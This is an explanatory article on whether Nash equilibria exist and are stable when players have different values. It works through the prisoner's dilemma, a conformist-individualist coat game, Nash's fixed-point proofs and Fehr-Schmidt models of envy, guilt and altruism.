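# Can a stable Nash equilibrium exist when players have different values and utilities?

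## What do "equilibrium", "stable" and "different values" mean?

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what other people choose. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In the simplest textbook cases, every player wants the same sort of thing, usually as much money as possible. Real people differ more than that: one wants money, another wants a fair split, and a third wants the neighbours to think well of her. It is hard to say whether an equilibrium still exists among such people, and whether it would last, partly because "stable" and "different values" each have several meanings.

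### Players, payoffs and utilities

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a set of players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' pure strategies. A pure strategy is a single definite action or, in a longer game, a complete plan of action.

Nash called the number a payoff, a word that can mean two things. A material payoff is what a player receives in money, time or some other measurable good. A utility is the number the player tries to maximise, and it may include more than money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives winning and feeling guilty as examples of consequences that can matter to a player just as a cash prize can. A player can therefore maximise utility without being selfish. Someone who gives away ten pounds and is glad of it loses material payoff but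 gains utility. An equilibrium depends on utilities, but an experimenter usually controls only the material payoffs and has to infer what else the players value.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest utility against what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each pure strategy. In the usual theory, its utility is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when players may use mixed strategies.

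### The prisoner's dilemma

In the standard story a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal for confessing. Remaining silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) describes the game with four letters: T, the temptation payoff for defecting alone; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 it looks like this, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

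| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose for now that each player's utility is their own material payoff. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row either way, and the same is true for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

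It is also a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who deviates alone ends up worse off, not just no better off. Here the deviator's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Van Damme notes in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) that some games have no strict equilibrium, and that a strict equilibrium always consists of pure strategies. A player is willing to mix between two actions only if they are equally good, so dropping one of them would not lower their payoff.

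To conclude that they should defect, each player needs to know only the order of their own payoffs. If one player's payoffs were 900, 12, 11 and 2 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the equilibrium would be the same.

### The conformist and the individualist

Now take two people who must each choose a blue or a red coat for the same party, without knowing what the other will wear. The conformist wants to match and the individualist wants to differ. Each gets +1 for success and −1 for failure, with the conformist's utility first:

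| | Individualist in blue | Individualist in red |
|---|---|---|
| **Conformist in blue** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Conformist in red** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

This table is called matching pennies. *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions* (Cao, Gao and colleagues, 2012) uses it as part of a model of fashion, in which conformists want to match their neighbours in a social network and "rebels" want to differ from them. Two conformists can settle on one colour, and two rebels can settle on opposite colours. Only a conformist and a rebel can't settle, because one of them always wants to switch.

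There is no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell one of the two has failed and would gain 2 by changing coats. To find the mixed equilibrium, let *q* be the probability that the individualist wears blue. The conformist's expected utilities are then

- from blue: *q*(+1) + (1 − *q*)(−1) = 2*q* − 1
- from red: *q*(−1) + (1 − *q*)(+1) = 1 − 2*q*

If *q* is above 1/2, blue is strictly better for the conformist, who therefore wears it for certain. The individualist's best response is then to wear red for certain, which makes *q* zero and contradicts the assumption. If *q* is below 1/2, the same argument with blue and red swapped also leads to a contradiction, so *q* must be 1/2. Let *p* be the probability that the conformist wears blue. The individualist gets 1 − 2*p* from blue and 2*p* − 1 from red, and by the same argument *p* must also be 1/2. So the game has exactly one equilibrium,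 in which each player wears blue with probability 1/2 and has an expected utility of 0.

In this equilibrium, the individualist chooses by tossing a fair coin, so the conformist does equally well with blue, red or any mixture of the two. The conformist's own coin toss serves only to keep the individualist indifferent, and van Damme asks why a player would want to do that. He therefore remarks that mixed equilibria "seem unstable", though whether they are depends on how stability is defined.

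The two games illustrate a more general result. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, studied networks in which each player has two actions and their own payoff table. They proved that any such game is equivalent to one with only three types of player: conformists, rebels, and stubborn players, who do the same thing whatever their neighbours do. The conversion may require some extra stubborn neighbours. The coat game includes conformists and rebels. By their definition, both players in the prisoner's dilemma are stubborn, since defection is always better for them.

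### Four meanings of "stable"

In the weakest sense, an equilibrium is stable if no player gains by deviating alone. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition by definition, so both games have a stable equilibrium in this sense, and the word "stable" is redundant. People who ask whether an equilibrium is stable normally mean something stronger.

"Stable" may mean that the equilibrium survives small errors in the utilities. In *Computational Game Theory*, lecture slides from a Swedish university course, Dán (2025) asks what happens if the utility functions in the model are inaccurate. An equilibrium is robust if every game with nearly the same utilities has an equilibrium close to it. Mutual defection meets this condition. The smallest advantage of defecting in the table is 1, so defection remains the better action if every number changes by less than 0.5.

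The coin-tossing equilibrium is robust too, which may come as a surprise. Suppose the conformist likes matching in blue slightly more than matching in red, and gets 1.2 from it instead of 1. The conformist is now indifferent when 2.2*q* − 1 = 1 − 2*q*, which gives *q* ≈ 0.476. The equilibrium has moved a little and has not vanished. (The conformist, whose taste is the one that changed, still wears blue exactly half the time. It is the individualist who adjusts.)

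Nash's own paper contains an equilibrium that fails this test. In the last of its six short examples, both players get 1 if they both choose their first strategies, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second strategy is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone still gets 0. Nash called it "an example of instability". If Row got an extra 0.01 for switching alone, Row's first strategy would be better whatever Column did, so the equilibrium would disappear, with no other equilibrium nearby. Such cases are exceptional. Van Damme sets out a theorem, proved by John Harsanyi in 1973, that in almost all finite games every equilibrium shifts continuously when the utilities change slightly. Strict equilibria always do. However, the theorem covers only small changes, and if a player turns out to care about fairness, the change in utilities may be large.

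In a third sense, an equilibrium is dynamically stable if play returns to it after someone makes a mistake or experiments a little. Whether this happens depends on how the players adjust, so the adjustment rule has to be stated first. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is stable under most sensible rules, because a player who slips into cooperating can always do better by going back to defecting. *Agentic Markets* (2025) proves this for one such rule, in which players repeatedly shift their probabilities of cooperating and defecting in whichever direction raises their utility. If the steps are small enough, play reaches mutual defection from any starting point.

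If the players in the coat game instead take turns making their best response, they never settle at the mixed equilibrium of one half each. Suppose both start in blue. The individualist changes to red, the conformist follows, the individualist goes back to blue, and the conformist follows again, which returns them to the start. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) restates and extends a well-known result in evolutionary game theory. Under the adjustment processes this result covers, play that starts near an equilibrium stays near it and converges to it if and only if the equilibrium is strict. Mixed equilibria can be stable under other rules.

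Finally, game theorists call an equilibrium strong if no group of players can all gain by deviating together. Nash left this requirement out of his definition because his theory assumes that players act without collaboration or communication. Mutual defection is not strong, because if both players switch to cooperation, each goes from 1 to 3. They might not keep to such an agreement, since each could then gain a further 2 by breaking it. The coin-tossing equilibrium in the coat game is strong, because the two utilities always add up to zero, so no joint change can make both players better off.

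Each game has an equilibrium that is stable in three of the four senses, but the two equilibria fail different ones. Mutual defection is unstable only if the players can agree to change their strategies together. In the coin-tossing equilibrium, no such agreement would benefit both players, but they never settle into it if they take turns playing best responses. Whether a stable equilibrium can exist among players with different values therefore depends on the kind of stability, and a simple yes or no is likely to mislead.

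### Three ways in which players can differ

Utility numbers cannot be compared across players, so a difference in their size does not count as a difference in values. If Row's utility from some outcome is 100 and Column's is 2, it does not follow that Row enjoys it more, because multiplying all of Row's numbers by fifty would not change anything Row would do. The Internet Encyclopedia illustrates this by writing the same game several times with very different numbers, and Nash thought it "unnecessarily restrictive" to assume that payoffs are comparable at all. People can compare material payoffs such as wages, and an envious player does, but that player's own utility already includes the comparison.

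Players can have a conflict of interest even when they have the same values. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners have identical values because each cares only about their own payoff and counts it in the same way. They still disagree about which outcome is best, because each would like to be the one who defects alone. Economists use the term "heterogeneous preferences" for differences in what players value or how much weight they give it.

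The simplest case is a difference in tastes over outcomes, as in the coat game. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives another example, in which Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide whether to give their cap to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 3, and both together at 4. Then keeping one's cap while receiving the other's is worth 4, a swap is worth 3, no exchange is worth 1, and giving one's cap away for nothing is worth 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, with a strict equilibrium in which both keep the caps they like less. In the coat game, opposite tastes removed every pure equilibrium, so knowing that tastes differ is not enough to tell whether a game has one.

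Players can also differ in how much weight they give other people's payoffs. Take the cell of the prisoner's dilemma in which Row gets 0 and Column gets 5. A selfish Row values it at 0. A Row who adds half of Column's payoff to their own values it at 2.5, and a Row who resents being behind may value it at less than 0. These are three different games, even though the money is the same in each. Wanting to look generous has a similar effect, except that utility then depends on what other people believe rather than what they receive.

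The remaining kind of difference shows only when outcomes are uncertain or when a player's own values conflict. Two people may both prefer more money to less and still disagree about a gamble. Given a choice between 2 for certain and an even chance of 5 or 0, someone whose utility equals the money expects a utility of 2.5 from the gamble and takes it. Someone whose utility is the square root of the money expects about 1.12 from the gamble, against 1.41 from the sure thing, and declines. This difference doesn't change the equilibrium in either of the two small games. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the order of the payoffs matters. In the coat game, each player has only two possible results, success and failure, so the fair coin remains the equilibrium however much more a player values success. In games with mixed equilibria and a wider range of results, attitudes to risk can change the equilibrium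 probabilities.

All of this assumes that players judge a gamble by its average utility, but some people may judge it by its worst result or by some other rule. A person torn between money and loyalty may also have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other, so no single number would describe what an outcome is worth to her. Nash's definition requires such a number for every player, so anyone applying it to her must first decide what to use instead.

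## Must players share values for an equilibrium to exist?

Players need not share values for an equilibrium to exist. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, however the players' utilities relate to one another. The result was first established for two players with completely opposed interests, whose utilities always add up to zero. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) notes that in this case the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to the "main theorem" of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's earlier theory of games. Nash extended the result to any number of players and to players whose interests are only partly opposed.

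Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries. So if the players are interchangeable, including in their values, the game has an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy. Players with different values are still guaranteed an equilibrium, but not one in which they all use the same strategy.

### How the proof works

The 1950 proof takes less than a page. It uses a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941, which David Gale suggested to Nash. The theorem concerns rules that assign to each point of a set a collection of points from the same set. Under certain conditions, at least one point, called a fixed point, must belong to its own collection.

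In Nash's proof, a "point" is a combination of mixed strategies, one for each player, and the rule maps each point to all the combinations of best responses to it. A fixed point is therefore a combination in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others, which is the definition of an equilibrium. The rest of the proof verifies that Kakutani's conditions hold. The coat game, in which the conformist wears blue with probability *p* and the individualist with probability *q*, is simple enough to illustrate each condition.

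The set of strategy combinations has to be compact and convex. The pairs (*p*, *q*) form a square with sides of length 1. The square is compact because it is bounded and includes its edges, and convex because a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With more players or strategies, the set has more dimensions but is still compact and convex.

Each player must always have at least one best response. The utility of a mixed strategy is an average of the utilities of its pure strategies, so it can't exceed the utility of the best one. Since there are finitely many pure strategies, one of them must be best.

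The set of best responses must be convex. If two strategies both give a player the highest available utility, any mixture of them gives an average of two equal numbers, so it is also a best response. When *q* is 1/2, blue and red are equally good for the conformist, so every *p* from 0 to 1 is a best response.

Finally, the rule must have a closed graph, meaning that best responses remain best in the limit. As *q* falls towards 1/2 from above, the conformist's best response stays at *p* = 1, which is still one of the best responses at *q* = 1/2. This holds in general because expected utilities change continuously with the probabilities, so any strategy that was better at the limit would already have been better just before it.

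When all the conditions are met, Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point. In the coat game, the fixed point is where the two players' best-response lines meet in the square. The conformist's line runs along *p* = 0 while *q* is below 1/2, crosses the square at *q* = 1/2, and continues along *p* = 1. The individualist's line runs along *q* = 1 while *p* is below 1/2, crosses at *p* = 1/2, and continues along *q* = 0. The lines meet at *p* = *q* = 1/2. If the conformist refused to randomise, only the two ends of the stretch across the square would remain, and the lines would no longer meet. The convexity condition rules out such gaps.

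A year later Nash gave a second proof, which he considered a great improvement. It replaces the collection of best responses with a single adjustment to each player's probabilities. The adjustment takes the current probability of each pure strategy and adds the amount the player would gain by switching to it, counting losses as zero. It then divides each result by one plus the player's total gain, so that the probabilities sum to 1. If both players start in blue, the conformist would gain nothing by switching, and the individualist would gain 2 by switching to red. The adjustment therefore leaves *p* at 1 and lowers *q* from 1 to 1/3.

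This adjustment is continuous, so an older theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees a combination that it leaves unchanged. Nash then showed that nobody can gain at such a combination. Among the pure strategies a player is using, at least one does no better than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If the player had a positive gain from any other strategy, the division would shrink the probability of the zero-gain strategy. Since the adjustment changes nothing at this combination, all the gains must be zero.

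Nash did not offer the adjustment as a description of how people behave, and repeating it does not always lead to an equilibrium. In the coat game it leads away from one. If the players start at *p* = 0.51 and *q* = 0.5, one adjustment moves them to *p* = 0.51 and *q* = about 0.490, which is roughly 1.4 times as far from the equilibrium. The theorem proves that an equilibrium exists, which guarantees only the weakest of the four kinds of stability.

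### Why no common scale is needed

The proof uses a player's utility function only to calculate that player's own best responses. Nash never adds two players' utilities, subtracts one from the other, or compares how much the two players care.

This is why rescaling one player's utilities doesn't change the equilibria. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number *a* and adding a constant *c* turns a strategy's expected utility *U* into *aU* + *c*. Whichever strategy had the largest *U* still has the largest *aU* + *c*, so the player's best responses stay the same. For example, with *a* = 50 and *c* = 7, the conformist gets 57 for matching and −43 for failing to match. Blue is then worth 100*q* − 43 and red is worth 57 − 100*q*, which are equal when *q* = 1/2, as before.

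The constant can even depend on what the other players do. Tewolde (2021) proves this in general in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*. Suppose the conformist loves to see other people in red and gets an extra 10 whenever the individualist wears it. This changes the conformist's utilities a lot, but the extra 10 does not depend on what the conformist wears, so it gives the conformist no reason to choose differently. Some differences in values, even strong ones, therefore have no effect on the equilibria.

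Tewolde also proved the converse. If a rule for replacing each player's utility in each outcome with another number leaves the equilibria of every game unchanged, it must multiply each player's utilities by a positive number and add constants of the kind just described. The proof first uses games in which all players but one are indifferent between all outcomes. The equilibria of such a game are exactly the combinations of strategies in which the remaining player plays a best response, so a rule that preserves equilibria must also preserve best responses. Tewolde then shows that equal differences in utility must remain equal after the change, so only straight-line formulas are possible.

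Changing a player's utility numbers can move an equilibrium even if she ranks the outcomes as before. Suppose a smuggler can stay at home for a sure 1, or go out and get 4 if the coast patrol is resting and 0 if it is not. The patrol gets 1 for being out when she is out or resting when she stays at home, and 0 otherwise. This game has no pure equilibrium. In the mixed one, the patrol rests with a probability *r* that makes the smuggler indifferent between going out and staying at home, so 4*r* = 1 and *r* = 1/4. Taking the square root of each of her utilities preserves her ranking of the outcomes, but the condition becomes 2*r* = 1, so the patrol rests half the time. An equilibrium exists in both cases, but its location depends on how strongly the smuggler prefers one outcome to another, compared with her other preferences and not with anyone else's.

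*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to define mixed equilibria from rankings alone, which Vincent Conitzer had conjectured nobody could do. Each player ranks their own actions for each way the others might act. Each ranking counts as a ballot, weighted by the probability that the others act that way, and a voting rule picks the best response. The smuggler ranks going out first if the patrol rests and staying at home first if it does not. Under the Borda count, which awards points according to an action's place on each ballot, the two actions tie when *r* = 1/2, whatever utilities she might have assigned to the outcomes.

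Gemp and colleagues also rely on Kakutani's theorem, so an equilibrium exists if the voting rule gives convex sets of winners and has a closed graph. The Borda count meets both conditions. Ordinary expected utility also counts as a voting rule, in which each ballot gives every action a numerical score. I would hesitate to call Conitzer's conjecture simply wrong, though, because the voting rule now partly replaces the numbers, and a different rule can give a different equilibrium.

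Other parts of game theory do require comparing utility between people. *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley, 1967) discusses bargaining, in which the parties must decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it". A theory that selects an efficient or fair settlement has to weigh one person's gain against another's.

### Beyond finite games

Players often have infinitely many actions to choose from, as when a person decides how much to give to charity or a firm sets a price. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, showed that a mixed equilibrium still exists if each player's set of pure strategies is compact and utilities are continuous. Kakutani's theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only in finitely many dimensions, and the set of mixtures over infinitely many actions has infinitely many. Glicksberg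 approximated this set with smaller sets, each spanned by finitely many of its points, found an approximate fixed point in each, and showed that these cluster around an exact one. Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem in much the same way that year.

Debreu (1952), in *A Social Equilibrium Existence Theorem*, let a player's options depend on what the others do, as when prices limit what a shopper can afford. He also weakened the convexity condition, requiring only that the best responses form a contractible set, which is one that can shrink continuously to a single point while staying within itself. This allows a crescent, which is not convex, but still rules out two separate points. Kenneth Arrow and Debreu later used the theorem to prove that a competitive market economy has an equilibrium.

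In 1965 J. B. Rosen gave a condition under which players with continuous choices do not need to randomise. He assumed that strategy sets are compact and convex and that each player's utility is continuous and is concave in the player's own strategy. Concave means that a compromise between two strategies is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities. Rosen also let the players share a constraint, such as a limit on their combined use of a river. (He gave a stricter condition for the equilibrium to be unique, which matters for stability.)

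Suppose the coats come in every shade from 0 (pure blue) to 1 (pure red). The conformist chooses *x*, the individualist chooses *y*, and the conformist's utility is −(*x* − *y*)². If the individualist wants to be exactly 0.2 redder than the conformist, with utility −(*y* − *x* − 0.2)², both utilities are concave and Rosen's theorem applies. In equilibrium, both wear pure red, since the individualist would like a redder coat but none is available.

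If the individualist instead wants to be as different as possible, with utility (*x* − *y*)², concavity fails, and the individualist's best choice is always pure blue or pure red. The conformist wants to match that choice, but the individualist would then switch to the other end, so no pair of definite shades satisfies both. Glicksberg's theorem still guarantees a mixed equilibrium. In one, the conformist wears the purple halfway between, and the individualist tosses a coin between pure blue and pure red. The players disagree in both versions, so whether a pure equilibrium exists here depends on the shape of each player's preferences.

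So far, every player is assumed to know the others' values. In 1967 and 1968 John Harsanyi showed how to drop this assumption by treating a player's values as a "type" that chance selects and only that player learns. A strategy then specifies an action for every type the player might be, and each player maximises expected utility given their beliefs about the others' types. With finitely many types and actions, the result is another finite game, so Nash's theorem applies. The solution is called a Bayesian equilibrium.

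Suppose there are again only two colours, and the conformist thinks there is a 70% chance that the other guest is also a conformist and a 30% chance that he is an individualist. Suppose also that the conformist wears blue, while the other guest wears blue if he is a conformist and red if he is an individualist. The other guest gets what he wants in either case. The conformist has a 70% chance of matching if he wears blue, so his expected payoff is 0.4 from blue and −0.4 from red. Neither guest can gain by changing colour, so this is a pure equilibrium. The original coat game had none, so not knowing each other's values can make it easier for players to settle on stable choices.

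Existence is harder to prove when a player, such as someone torn between money and loyalty, can't put a single number on what an outcome is worth. Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1975 that an equilibrium can exist without utility numbers. They use only the set of actions each player strictly prefers to their current one, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a situation in which no player has such an action available. The proof requires compact and convex sets of actions, and available options that vary continuously. It also requires that a strict preference survive sufficiently small changes to the options and to what others do, and that a player's current action not be a mixture of actions they prefer to it.

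These conditions do not require a player to be able to compare every pair of options, or even to have consistent preferences. Someone may prefer the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the sea, so that none of the three is best. But if she can also choose a lottery over them, and prefers one lottery to another when it is more likely to give her the better holiday of the two, then she prefers no other option to a one-third chance of each. Equilibrium here means only that each player prefers no alternative to her choice, not that her choice is the best one, so a player who cannot compare two options may stay with either.

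David Schmeidler's 1973 theorem covers populations so large that no individual affects the total, such as voters or drivers choosing between roads. He modelled the players as a continuum and showed that an equilibrium exists even when their utilities differ, subject to continuity and a technical condition. If each player cares only about their own action and the share of the population choosing each action, there is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Suppose a city contains conformists, who want to wear the majority colour, and rebels, who want to wear the minority colour. If exactly half the city wears blue, there is no majority, and no one has a reason to change coats. The even split replaces the coin-tossing needed with two people. Schmeidler could also recover Nash's theorem by replacing each player with a block of tiny ones.

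### What the proof does require

For games with numerical utilities, the existence proofs assume that each player's utility is a fixed, continuous function of the strategies and that it makes the set of best responses convex (or at least contractible). They also assume suitable strategy sets, which a finite game with mixed strategies always has. If utility depends on what observers believe, it may not be a fixed function of the strategies, because the same actions can then be worth different amounts. The other assumptions can fail too, and some games have no equilibrium even if the players randomise.

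Envy and altruism over material payoffs don't prevent an equilibrium from existing in a finite game. Each combination of pure strategies gives every player a definite material payoff, and a player's envy or altruism converts those payoffs into a utility, which is also a single number. Nash allowed utilities to be any real numbers. Averaging them over the players' probabilities gives the continuity and convexity that his existence proof needs.

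Take the prisoner's dilemma with an envious Row, who subtracts half of any amount by which she is behind, and an altruistic Column, who adds half of Row's payoff to his own. The material payoffs stay as they were, and the utilities become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 4.5 | −2.5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1, 1.5 |

Row still does better by defecting whatever Column does. When Row defects, Column now gets 2.5 from cooperating and 1.5 from defecting, so he cooperates. This is the only equilibrium, and it is strict. It gives Row 5 in money and Column nothing. The players' values are about as far apart as they could be, and the outcome is hardly fair, but each player would do worse by changing strategy alone.

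An envious player might compare average earnings instead of the earnings in each outcome. Her utility would then no longer be an average of the numbers in a payoff table, so Nash's argument would not apply directly. If she subtracts a penalty for being behind on average, her utility is concave in her own probabilities, and Rosen's theorem still provides an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A player who gets extra pleasure from being ahead on average is harder to handle, because this makes her utility convex and can leave her with two best responses but no best response among the mixtures between them.

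## How do envy, guilt and altruism change the equilibria?

A finite game still has at least one equilibrium when players are envious or altruistic, but these motives can change which outcomes are equilibria and how many there are. Dislike of inequality and concern for other people affect the prisoner's dilemma differently, even though both are reasons to cooperate.

### Envy and guilt

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for people who dislike inequality. With two players, player *i*'s utility is

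*x*ᵢ − α·max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β·max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

where *x*ᵢ is the player's own material payoff and *x*ⱼ is the other player's. The weight α measures envy, the dislike of being behind, and β measures guilt, the dislike of being ahead. At most one of the two penalties applies at a time, and neither applies when the payoffs are equal. Players apply the formula to each outcome before averaging over probabilities.

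A player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping £1 and giving it to the other player, because narrowing the gap by £2 makes up for the lost £1. A player who is behind and has α = 4 will give up £1 if this takes at least £1.25 from the other player.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0 and less than 1, since a person with β = 1 would be willing to burn a pound to reduce their lead. They also assumed that α is at least as large as β, because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead. They believed that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but left such people out because they would hardly affect the equilibria of the games studied.

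In a later survey, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) defend treating such feelings as ordinary preferences because people give less, and punish less, when giving and punishing cost more. In experiments where one person divides money with another, most people's choices are also consistent enough for a utility function to describe them. When people have these preferences, one person's money also matters to others. Echenique and Núñez (2026) observe in *Compromise by "Multimatum"* that this turns private consumption into something like a public good.

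### The prisoner's dilemma again

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects alone is 5 ahead, and one who cooperates alone is 5 behind. Row's utilities are therefore:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 | −5α |
| **Row defects** | 5 − 5β | 1 |

Column's utilities have the same form, with Column's own α and β. If Column cooperates, Row is willing to cooperate when 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, or β ≥ 0.4. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both players have a β of at least 0.4. If one player is selfish, that player defects whatever the other does, so the other does better by defecting too, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

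Envy does not appear in this condition, because nobody is behind when both cooperate. Mutual defection remains a strict equilibrium however much guilt the players feel, because when the other player defects, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives −5α. Two players with β above 0.4 therefore have two strict equilibria in pure strategies, and each would remain an equilibrium after a small change in the utilities. At exactly 0.4, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but not a strict one, and if β fell to 0.39 it would no longer be an equilibrium.

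With two equilibria, a player has to guess what the other will do. Let *p* be the probability that Column cooperates. Cooperating is at least as good for Row as defecting when

3*p* − 5α(1 − *p*) ≥ (5 − 5β)*p* + (1 − *p*)

If β is above 0.4, this rearranges to

*p* ≥ (1 + 5α)/(5α + 5β − 1)

With β = 0.6, Row gains 1 by cooperating if Column cooperates. If Column defects, Row loses 4 by cooperating when α is 0.6 and 11 when α is 2. Row therefore needs to be at least 80% sure that Column will cooperate when α is 0.6, and about 92% sure when α is 2. Envy leaves the cooperative equilibrium in place but makes it harder to reach, because a small doubt about the other player can make an envious person defect.

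Strangers have good reason for such doubts. To match the results of bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population in which 30% of people have β = 0, another 30% have β = 0.25, and 40% have β = 0.6. The chance that both people in a random pair have β = 0.6 is 16%, and if each knows the other's β, mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium. If people know only the percentages, nobody cooperates in equilibrium. At most 40% of strangers could be willing to cooperate, and since α is at least as large as β, even the least envious of them would need to expect 80% of strangers to cooperate. Uncertainty about the other player's values therefore removes the better of the two equilibria here, whereas in the coat game it made a pure equilibrium possible.

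Cooperation is easier if one player moves first and the other sees the move. Suppose the first player is selfish and the second has β = 0.6. The second player will answer cooperation with cooperation, because cooperating is then worth 3 to them and defecting only 2, and will answer defection with defection. The selfish player cooperates because they expect 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. These plans form the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is a best response from every point at which that player might have to act. If the selfish player moves second, both players defect, because the first player knows that the other will answer cooperation with defection. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who moved at the same time.

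### Altruism and spite

An altruist in the linear model puts a positive weight *w* on the other player's material payoff, regardless of who is ahead, so the utility is *x*ᵢ + *w*·*x*ⱼ. A spiteful player has a negative *w*. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) applies this model to two-player, two-action games and shows that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma if both weights exceed (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with the payoffs used here.

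A player who expects the other to cooperate gets 3 + 3*w* from cooperating and 5 from defecting. A player who expects the other to defect gets 5*w* from cooperating and 1 + *w* from defecting. Cooperation is the better reply to cooperation if *w* is above 2/3, and the better reply to defection if *w* is above 1/4. If both players have the same weight, the pure equilibria are:

| Weight on the other's payoff | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Pure equilibria |
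|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4, including spite | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate | One defects and the other cooperates |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

Unlike guilt, strong altruism removes mutual defection as an equilibrium, so the players don't need to trust each other to cooperate. With moderate altruism (*w* = 0.5), each player would defect against a cooperator but would cooperate with a defector rather than let both end up with 1. Two equally altruistic players can therefore reach an equilibrium in which one gets 5 and the other gets 0.

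Powers and colleagues also conclude that altruism can reduce inequality. Their proof compares the players' utilities, which include their feelings for each other, before and after adding altruism to a fixed outcome. If altruism changes the equilibrium, the players' money can become less equal. For example, two selfish players both defect and get 1 each, while with two players at *w* = 0.5, one can end up with 5 more than the other.

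If one player dislikes inequality and the other is a moderate altruist, there may be no pure equilibrium. Suppose Row has α = β = 0.6 and Column has *w* = 0.5. Row wants to do what Column does, and Column wants to do the opposite of what Row does, like the conformist and the individualist. The only equilibrium is mixed. Column cooperates with probability 0.8, which leaves Row indifferent, and Row cooperates with probability 2/3, which leaves Column indifferent. Making both players kinder has removed the strict equilibrium that two selfish players would have.

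### One selfish player in a group

In groups, players may compare themselves with each of the others or with the group as a whole. Fehr and Schmidt's model uses individual comparisons and divides the total envy and the total guilt by *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of players. *ERC: A Theory of Equity, Reciprocity, and Competition* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000) assumes that people care about their own payoff and how it compares with the group average. A player who earns 5 while two others earn 0 and 10 has exactly the average payoff, so in Bolton and Ockenfels's model she is satisfied with her relative standing. In Fehr and Schmidt's, she feels guilt towards the player who earns 0 and envy towards the player who earns 10.

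Group comparisons matter in a public-goods game. Each of *n* players has the same amount of money and decides how much to contribute to a common pot. Every unit contributed returns *a* units to every player, including the contributor. Contributing increases the group's total because *a* is more than 1/*n*, but it costs the contributor money because *a* is less than 1, so selfish players contribute nothing.

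Fehr and Schmidt proved that a player with *a* + β < 1 never contributes either. A contribution of one unit costs such a player 1 − *a* and relieves at most β worth of guilt. Let *k* be the number of players of this kind. If

*k*/(*n* − 1) > *a*/2

then the only equilibrium is one in which nobody contributes anything. With *n* = 4 and *a* = 0.4, one such player is enough, because 1/3 is greater than 0.2. The player need not be wholly selfish. With *a* = 0.4, anyone whose β is below 0.6 counts towards *k*, including a person who would gladly give a poorer player 40 pence if it cost her only 30.

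To see why one free rider is enough to make a contributor withdraw, suppose four players have £10 each, and three contribute all of it while the fourth contributes nothing. The contributors get £12 each and the free rider gets £22. A contributor's utility is 12 − 10α/3, because she is £10 behind one of the three other players. If she withdraws her £10, she and the free rider get £18 each and the two remaining contributors get £8 each, so her utility is 18 − 20β/3. She keeps contributing only if 2β − α is at least 1.8. Since α is at least as large as β, β would have to be at least 1.8, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out.

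The result depends on the assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. A contributor with β = 0.95 and no envy would have 2β − α = 1.9 and would keep contributing. Three such people could all keep contributing fully while the fourth person rides free. Cooperation collapses because contributors resent the free rider and also bear the cost of contributing.

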